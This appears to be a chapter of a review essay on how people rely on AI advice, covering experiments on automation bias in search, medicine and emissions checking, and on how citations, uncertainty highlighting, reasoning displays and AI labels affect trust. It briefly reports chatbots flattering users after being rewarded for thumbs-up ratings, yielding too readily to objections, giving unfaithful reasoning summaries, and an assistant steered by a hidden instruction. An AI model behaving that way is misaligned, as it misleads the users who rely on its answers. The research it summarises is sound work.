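### Too little weight and too much

Research on algorithm aversion seems to show that people can be reluctant to rely on machines. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's, and those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it. Logg, Minson and Moore, by contrast, found that people preferred advice from algorithms.

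Logg and colleagues used a common measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose you guess that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, an algorithm estimates 50,000, and you settle on 32,000. You moved 12,000 of the 30,000 between your guess and the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted it completely. The weight is negative if you moved away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matched your first guess.

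People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In a study by Logg and colleagues, participants gave advice from algorithms an average weight of about 0.45. Family doctors estimating cancer risk with an AI gave its advice a weight of 0.54.

Whether these weights are too low depends on how accurate the adviser is. If two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

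(your typical error)² / ((your typical error)² + (the adviser's typical error)²)

where "typical error" means the standard deviation of the errors. For two equally good estimates, this gives 0.5. If the algorithm's typical error is half of yours, it gives 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A weight of 0.45 would then be more than people usually give a human adviser, but still much less than the algorithm deserves.

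Differences between the experiments explain much of the apparent conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the algorithm's mistakes, then had them choose between the algorithm and a human forecaster. Logg and colleagues mostly let people combine an algorithm's estimate with their own, without showing them how accurate the algorithm had been. People's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than lay people did.

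Both results are compatible with automation bias because the average weight people give to advice does not show whether they distinguish good advice from bad. Someone who gives every suggestion a weight of 0.45 underuses the good ones and is misled by the bad ones.

In a recent experiment, people reacted less strongly to generative AI's errors than algorithm aversion would suggest. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

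If the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, a try would be worth $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five. Participants lowered their bids by 6 cents when the value had fallen by 20 cents, and they undervalued the most accurate tool most. Some of this may reflect caution about losing money or doubts about their ability to write the prompt. Bids did not differ significantly by whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams, although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more.

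### Wrong answers from AI search

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared AI search with ordinary search in an experiment with 90 Americans. For each of five pairs of cars, participants chose the car with more cargo space for its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences and gave no sources.

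People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per decision, while people using a search engine took 3.4. On the first four pairs, where the model was usually right, the AI users chose correctly 95% of the time and the search-engine users 92%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the AI group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine group. All 27 people who received a wrong answer from the tool chose the wrong car, and none of them tried another query. The other 24 all chose correctly after receiving a correct answer, often because they had asked in their own words or looked up each measurement separately. The AI group rated its tool as no less reliable than the other group rated the search engine.

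In a second experiment, with 120 people, the researchers tested a warning. The tool highlighted a measurement in red when the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less. On a hard question, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also highlighted the other numbers in green. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again.

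The researchers designed the second experiment so that the wrong numbers usually had low probabilities and a repeated query would return the right ones. If a model gave a wrong number a high probability, the number would not be marked red and might even be marked green. Both experiments took place in spring 2023 with models that are now long out of date, so they are poor evidence of how often today's AI search misleads people. They are better evidence of what people do when a fluent answer is wrong and nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

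### Checking suggestions one at a time

Participants in the car experiments wanted an answer and were not specifically told to look for errors. People might be more alert in the many jobs that now consist of checking a machine's work.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how often people accept wrong answers from machines. They recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a suggested figure, and people said whether it was correct. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had written them. They scored people on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

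Participants judged about 67% of the suggestions correctly. They would have scored 43% by accepting every suggestion, so most people were checking. They caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule about which emissions to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Most attempts to change people's behaviour did little. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Making the first three suggestions all correct or all wrong also made no difference, which is surprising if people quickly learn to trust or distrust a machine.

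Some participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, including fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical model. The abstract nonetheless presents the lower rejection rate as a harmful shortcut.

People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

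Experts make such mistakes too. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system. The AI reduced their average error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0.

The result looks worse when estimates are judged by whether they fall on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Experts who were first on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 judgements (about 7%), while experts followed it from the wrong side to the correct one in only 29. An estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of the threshold. For example, if the true figure is 26% and an expert lowers an estimate from 40% to 24% after seeing the AI's estimate of 10%, the error shrinks from 14 points to 2, but the new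 estimate is on the wrong side.

Half of the judgements had a ten-second countdown. These harmful changes were no more frequent under the countdown, but experts relied on the AI more, and the estimates that ended on the wrong side were further from the truth. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Nobody made a second set of estimates without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have happened because people read a difficult image differently the second time.

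### Doctors with chatbots

In the best-known trial of doctors using a chatbot, the doctors relied on it too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. Physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual reference sources, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

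*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with more favourable results. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Other researchers have deliberately put errors into the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into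 three of the six recommendations.

Those physicians scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were 28 points lower on average. Training in AI evidently did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. But every group had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with wrong advice than they would have with none.

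Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, and again put errors into three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9) higher than the other half. As with the highlighted car measurements, a warning helps when it appears beside the doubtful answer and is usually right.

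*Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment with the largest effects of wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In a real clinic, radiologists would probably soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

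If people are less accurate when the machine is wrong, that does not by itself prove they copied it, because the same cases may be hard for everyone. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a diagnostic tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Some of that gap may come from children whose symptoms would mislead both a clinician and a machine.

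Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) estimated how often doctors accept wrong diagnoses from an AI assistant in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions only in some, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

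On these figures, more than two-thirds of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have occurred anyway. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the assistant misled anyone, though it may have been too small to detect such an effect. The assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the doctor's three proposed diagnoses was correct, from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

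Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared information before patients saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than guessing. This is evidence that doctors didn't copy its output wholesale, but a test of general patterns in the notes could miss an occasional serious error.

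### Why accuracy and accepted errors can rise together

In the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. A single percentage can mislead here because it combines changes in both directions: physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the questions, since no group reconsidered without the AI.

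In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of them. That is 35% of the cases in which the AI could have misled a physician who was right, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. The 7% in the pathology study is also a share of all judgements, so it should be compared with the 2.3%.

The share of all answers that are accepted errors depends on two numbers:

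accepted errors = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

If a model is right 90% of the time and users accept 70% of its errors, then 7% of all answers (0.10 × 0.70) are errors that users accept. The table compares this model with an older one whose users are more careful. The comparison assumes that users accept every right answer and fix every error they notice.

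| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of them accepted | Final mistakes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Newer model | 10 | 70% | 7 |

Users of the newer model are much worse at catching errors than users of the older one, but they still end up with fewer mistakes. That advantage would disappear if they became less careful and accepted more than 80% of the newer model's errors.

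Suppose these people get 75 of 100 questions right without help, and the newer model reduces their mistakes from 25 to 7. If the model's errors are unrelated to what people know, they would have answered about five of those seven correctly on their own. A hospital could therefore reduce misdiagnoses overall and still misdiagnose some patients whom a doctor without AI would have diagnosed correctly.

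### When accepting without checking is reasonable

Checking takes time, so a check is worth making only if

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check finds the mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum 5% of the time, and the museum's website, which takes a minute to check, is always right. Checking saves time on average if a wasted trip would take more than 20 minutes, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, the trip would have to take more than 100 minutes. Sensible users therefore check less as a machine gets better, and accept a larger share of its remaining errors. So a high rate of accepted errors doesn't by itself show that people are careless.

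In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, the gauges were always right and on the same screen as the aid, so students could have caught a wrong instruction with a glance. They were busy with the joystick, but following four of the six wrong instructions is still hard to defend as a way to save time.

The chance that an answer is wrong also differs from question to question, and users usually know only how well the machine has done so far. The car-search tool had answered four questions well before the Toyota appeared, but people couldn't have learned from those answers that it would be confused about folded seats. When people can check only some answers, highlighting can help them choose the ones most likely to be wrong.

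Checking an answer also helps little if the person is unlikely to find the mistake. Most people in the emissions experiment could spot a mistyped number, but few noticed a broken accounting rule, and rereading the table for longer would not help someone who had misunderstood the rule. A user who overrules a more accurate machine on instinct may even add mistakes. Looking the answer up in an independent source is safer than thinking it over again.

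The person who saves time by not checking an answer may not be the one harmed if it is wrong. A doctor who skips a two-minute check saves time, but the patient bears most of the risk.

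## What makes people trust or discount a machine's answer

Whether people check a machine's answer depends partly on how much they trust the machine. They can rarely see how accurate it is, so they go by things they can see, such as the links under an answer or the company's name. Surveys measure how many people say they trust AI. Experiments can show which features of an answer change that trust, and a few also show whether the change makes trust better match the accuracy of the answers.

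### Use and stated trust

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. One of the researchers, Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, writes that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. (The earlier surveys covered six countries.)

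Among people who had asked AI factual questions, 75% trusted the answers. But only 21% said they used AI because its information was more reliable than what they found elsewhere, while 64% said they used it because it was faster and easier.

Percentages like these depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), which covers the previous year's survey of 12,217 people in six countries, reports that 29% trusted ChatGPT and 50% trusted AI search answers. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the 29% is a share of all respondents, including the 27% who had never heard of ChatGPT, while the 50% is a share of those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week. About 27% of all respondents had seen such answers in that week and trusted them.

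The same problem affects comparisons between chatbots. The last column of the table shows the share of people who trust each system divided by the share who have heard of it.

| System | Trust it, of everyone | Have heard of it | Trust it, of those who have heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 73% | about 40% |
| Google Gemini | 18% | 50% | about 36% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% | 32% | about 38% |
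| Meta AI | 12% | 46% | about 26% |
| DeepSeek | 4% | 20% | about 20% |

ChatGPT's large lead over Gemini and Copilot is therefore mostly due to more people knowing it. Equal shares of the public trust Meta AI and Copilot, but people who know Meta AI trust it much less than people who know Copilot trust Copilot.

Reported trust also depends on how the question is worded. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 20% of the public trust news from AI chatbots, with rates of 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. In the nine-country survey, 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers. The surveys covered different countries, but the first also asked about news from chatbots in general, while the second asked about answers people had received. People seem to think better of their own chatbot's answers than of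 AI in general, as did participants in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues.

None of these figures shows whether people trust AI too much. If a chatbot gets 95% of someone's questions right, trusting its answers is sensible, and the 83% of non-users who don't express trust may be missing something useful.

### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose a reader accepts 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a new design raises both figures by 10 points, the reader trusts the chatbot more but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To match trust to accuracy better, a design has to widen the 20-point gap between the two figures.

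A general rise in trust can still be worthwhile. If the chatbot gets 95 of 100 answers right, the new design leads the reader to accept 9.5 more right answers and only 0.5 more wrong ones. If it gets half right, the reader accepts five more right answers and five more wrong ones. The same design could therefore help users of an accurate chatbot and harm users of an inaccurate one.

Many experiments measure only how much people say they trust an answer. To learn whether trust is better placed, researchers have to compare people's responses to right and wrong answers, or to good and bad evidence.

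### Citations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several ways of presenting search answers on 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but the researchers randomly assigned people to see it as a plain AI answer, an AI answer with one added feature, or an ordinary search result described as not written by AI.

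After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was on a seven-point scale. The average of the five ratings is the measure of trust. Participants also said how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table shows differences from the plain AI answer, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
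|---|---|---|
| With references and links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| With uncertain statements highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| With other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

References raised trust by only about 0.07 standard deviations. For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also prepared a version with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.02 points lower for these versions, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

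Participants probably didn't notice the bad links because they seldom opened any. People who had references made about one extra click for every three answers and spent six seconds longer on each page. They spent the most extra time on the first answers they saw, but even a bad link in the first answer had no detectable effect on their trust. Only one link in each answer was bad, so the experiment tested only a mild case of a chatbot inventing its sources.

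In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people asked a chatbot questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

The researchers recorded who checked the answer but did not assign anyone to check, so the result does not show that checking reduces misplaced trust. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The 2025 survey found the opposite relationship, with 46% of people who trusted AI search answers saying they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Simon and colleagues suggest that people may click mainly to read more, or that they trust the answers because the pages they open confirm them. To separate these explanations,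 an experiment would have to ask a random half of its participants to open the links.

In Li and Aral's results, references also raised trust in a wrong answer about how governments fight inflation. The AI's answer included higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for falling prices, and cited an article on fighting deflation.

Citations may have a better effect on whether people rely on an answer than on how much they say they trust it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes earlier work by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. A link lets suspicious readers check an answer, which can help those who follow it judge how much to trust the answer. For everyone else, the link raises trust whether or not the answer is right. This matters for Google's AI Overviews, where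 many answers contain at least one detail that the cited pages do not support.

### Displays of uncertainty

Li and Aral highlighted claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online and in green if the claims had a valid source. Trust was 0.34 points lower on pages that showed only orange than on pages that showed both colours.

According to the paper's summary, highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but the averages suggest a narrower effect. If between a third and a half of the pages showed only orange, those pages would account for nearly all of the 0.16-point fall in trust, and the two-colour version would have changed trust by less than 0.05 points. People seem to have become more trusting when they saw support and less trusting when they saw only doubts, much as the designers of such displays would hope.

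It is harder to tell whether trust fell in the right places. The answers about inflation and vaccines both contained errors; the vaccine answer recommended boosters for too narrow an age range. Highlighting lowered trust in both, but also in the answers about taxes, healthcare and climate change. Readers who reject a sound answer about climate change because one sentence is orange are not judging more accurately. Participants rated whole answers, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they doubted only the orange sentences or everything on the page.

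People who saw the highlighting also spent five seconds less on each page. They had no links to open and could not ask the AI again, so they could do little with the warning except feel less sure. In the car-search experiment, highlighting improved people's choices because they could repeat their query. Uncertainty warnings seem to help most when the user can act on them.

According to Palod and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores for individual answers brought users' trust into line with an AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. If a system gives each of ten answers a confidence score of 70%, and the scores are accurate, about three of the answers are wrong, but the user can't tell from the scores which ones.

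Li and Aral also showed some people a line saying what percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The percentages were random, from 65 to 95 in the positive version and from 5 to 35 in the negative one, and were unrelated to the answers' accuracy. Trust was still 0.21 points lower with the negative version. Real ratings could carry some information, but users who like an answer may not know whether it is right, as OpenAI found when it rewarded ChatGPT for thumbs-up ratings.

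### Explanations

A chatbot can also explain its answer. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that this reasoning need not be an accurate record of how the model reached its conclusion, even though it looks like one.

One study tested whether explanations help people who can't work out the answer themselves. Each of the 125 participants, all of whom had finished high school, saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. An AI had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

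The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions. The acceptance rates in the table follow from the accuracy figures they report.

| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
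| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that they increase "false trust", meaning the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Its figures don't support the second claim. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% among those who saw a one-sided argument and 41.9% among those who saw the full reasoning. The paper attributes the 47.3% figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them close to guessing when they saw only an answer.

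The acceptance rates also count against the first claim. Seeing the full reasoning made people accept 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, so the reasoning seems to have contained some useful information. When people saw arguments on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so changes of 6 or 7 points could easily be chance. The experiment is too small to show that two-sided explanations work, but it gives a reason to test them on more people.

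Other studies give more support to the worry about false confidence. Palod and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people overestimated an LLM's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Differences in the task may partly explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. A physics student may spot a faulty step in a derivation even without being able to solve the problem, but a fluent explanation of a historical date contains no steps to test.

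The study deliberately made half of the AI's answers wrong, which also makes extra trust look more harmful than it would be with an accurate chatbot. If the same acceptance rates applied to a model that was right 95% of the time, seeing its full reasoning would lead people to accept about 14 more right answers and about 0.1 more wrong ones per 100 answers.

### Knowing that an AI wrote the answer

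People say they are wary of AI-generated material. In the 2025 survey, only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 21% for news made by AI with some human oversight and 62% for news made entirely by a human journalist. A label saying "written by AI" might therefore reduce trust considerably.

In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted the same text only 0.04 points more when it was presented as an ordinary search result instead of an AI answer. Li and Aral cite this in their summary as evidence that people trust AI search less, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that reshuffled people among the groups at random (p = 0.27, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time). The evidence for an effect on sharing was stronger. People were 0.14 points more willing to share an answer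 when they thought AI had not written it, perhaps because they worried about how they would look if an AI answer turned out to be wrong.

Labelling the answer as AI-written lowered trust in the mistaken advice about inflation but had no clear effect on trust in the mistaken advice about vaccines. With nine subjects compared, the label could have lowered trust in mistaken advice on one of them by chance. A label gives the same information about every AI answer, so by itself it can't help people tell good answers from bad ones. It could improve their judgement only if they took it as a reason to check.

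A label also does not always change how much an answer influences people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal quarrels, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply shifted their judgement just as much.

### Arguing back

Knowing that the other party is an AI may even make a conversation more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with a person. In both groups, an LLM wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial opinion.

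People who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. If someone says evening exercise ruins your sleep, you may want to convince them that yours is fine. Convincing a program seems less worthwhile, so people let the claim pass. Tomaino argues that they become more open to the other side because they spend less effort defending their own.

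This is compatible with the quarrel experiments, where the label made no difference to people's judgement. Participants in that comparison read a single reply and could not answer it, so reduced arguing could not have played a part. The experiments on conspiracy theories are compatible with Tomaino's account as well. Conversations with an AI also reduced belief when people thought they were talking with a human, so the effect doesn't depend on knowing it is an AI, but that knowledge could still make a difference.

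If the result holds for politics, the contests between AI and skilled human persuaders may have understated the AI's advantage, because participants didn't know whether they were talking with an AI or a person. But people have less reason to defend their exercise habits than their views on abortion, so the effect may be weaker on subjects they care about.

When people argue less with a chatbot, they end up closer to the truth if it is right and further from it if it is wrong, so their trust does not become more accurate. Arguing less may also remove a useful check. Someone who replies "But I sleep perfectly well after a run" gives the chatbot a chance to correct itself, and an evasive answer might show that its case was weak. Many chatbots change their position when a user objects, sometimes too readily. Telling people this could be a simple way to get them to argue more, but nobody seems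 to have tested whether it works.

### Political bias

People could also discount an answer because they think the chatbot or its owner has a political agenda. In Renault and colleagues' experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to fact checks they knew Grok had written, but not to ones they knew Perplexity had written. One possible reason is that the politics of Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, are well known, while few people could name the head of Perplexity.

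Thinking an answer is biased is also different from thinking it is false. Four of Li and Aral's five ratings rose and fell together fairly closely. The ratings for accuracy, believability and trustworthiness correlated at 0.87 to 0.95 with the general attitude that the five ratings shared, while the rating for lack of bias correlated at only 0.42 to 0.56. Some of this gap may come from the wording. To rate an answer as unbiased, people had to disagree with a statement that it was biased, and careless respondents may have missed the reversal. But a reader could also reasonably accept every fact in an answer about gun control and still suspect that it left some out.

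Such suspicion could help people match their trust to a chatbot's accuracy, especially because a chatbot can mislead with true statements, but only if they suspect the answers that really are slanted. In the sycophancy experiments by Rathje and colleagues, however, people saw bias in the chatbots that questioned them but not in those that agreed with them. If people mainly detect bias in answers they dislike, they will discount some valid corrections and accept a lot of flattery.

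Party differences in trust were otherwise modest. In spring 2024, Republicans trusted the AI answers more than Democrats did, and references raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. Public arguments about particular chatbots have changed a lot since then, so these differences may not have lasted.

### Familiarity and personal assistants

People who use AI more often also trust it more. In Li and Aral's study, frequent users of generative AI rated its answers higher than people who used it rarely or never, and the Reuters Institute found the same pattern for news. Trust probably leads people to use AI, and good experiences with it probably lead them to trust it, but surveys taken at one moment can't show how much each contributes.

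Experience would improve people's judgement if they found out which answers were wrong, but this may take a long time. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and its user checks one answer in ten, the user will discover a mistake about once in every 200 answers (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). Someone who asks five questions a day would find a mistake roughly every 40 days, and might reasonably come to think the chatbot is almost always right. The user would also learn little about which subjects it handles badly.

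Users quickly notice some mistakes, such as a wrong opening time that leads them to a locked door or code that doesn't run. They may not notice a wrong account of a tax rule for years, and they may never notice a misleading summary of a political dispute. Users may therefore come to trust a machine on questions where its mistakes are obvious, then extend that trust to questions where mistakes are hidden. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, even people who saw every failure of an AI tool made too small a change to the amount they would pay for it, so slow feedback is unlikely to be the only reason people misjudge these tools.

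An assistant that remembers its user could add to this. If it knows that a person is vegetarian and has two children, its dinner suggestions will fit better, and the person may take that as a sign that it is well informed about nutrition. In the 2025 survey, one person said they trusted AI search answers for being fast and "usually close to what I'm looking for". That is a good reason to keep using a tool, but a relevant answer can still be inaccurate.

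In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants trusted the assistant with the hidden instruction about as much as the ordinary one and rated it only slightly more biased. This is some evidence that familiarity doesn't make people much more alert. But the experiment didn't test personalisation, which every group had. A direct test would randomly assign people an assistant with or without a memory, and count how many of its right and wrong answers they accepted after several months.

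### Warnings and training

Li and Aral tested whether a brief explanation of how AI search works affects trust in its answers. Before showing participants the nine answers, they gave some of them a text adapted from Google's own description of its AI search. It said that the system relies on high-quality web pages, which reduces invented claims, but that it can also misread those pages or show bias. The text had no effect on trust on average, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

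This is a weak test of education, because the text came from a company describing its own product and gave more space to the advantages. The test still suggests that a short, balanced-sounding notice mainly reassures newcomers. The text could not have helped anyone find the mistake about inflation, because it didn't mention how to look for mistakes.

Even twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Warning people about slanted writing assistants also did not reduce the assistants' effect on their opinions.

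A lesson that makes people more suspicious can look like a success if researchers count only how often people accept wrong answers. Palod and colleagues describe work by Bo and colleagues in which several ways of discouraging reliance on LLM advice reduced over-reliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate. Someone who has learned to reject a fifth of all answers, whatever they contain, will accept fewer wrong answers but also reject a fifth of the right ones. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, that person will reject 19 right answers for every wrong one.

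Training might do better if it taught people a procedure, such as opening the link behind the claim that matters most or asking the chatbot for the strongest case against its own answer. Either takes under a minute. Asking for the opposing case would give people something like the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, but it would work only if the chatbot's arguments against its wrong answers were more convincing than those against its right ones. The experiment with 25 people per version leaves that uncertain.
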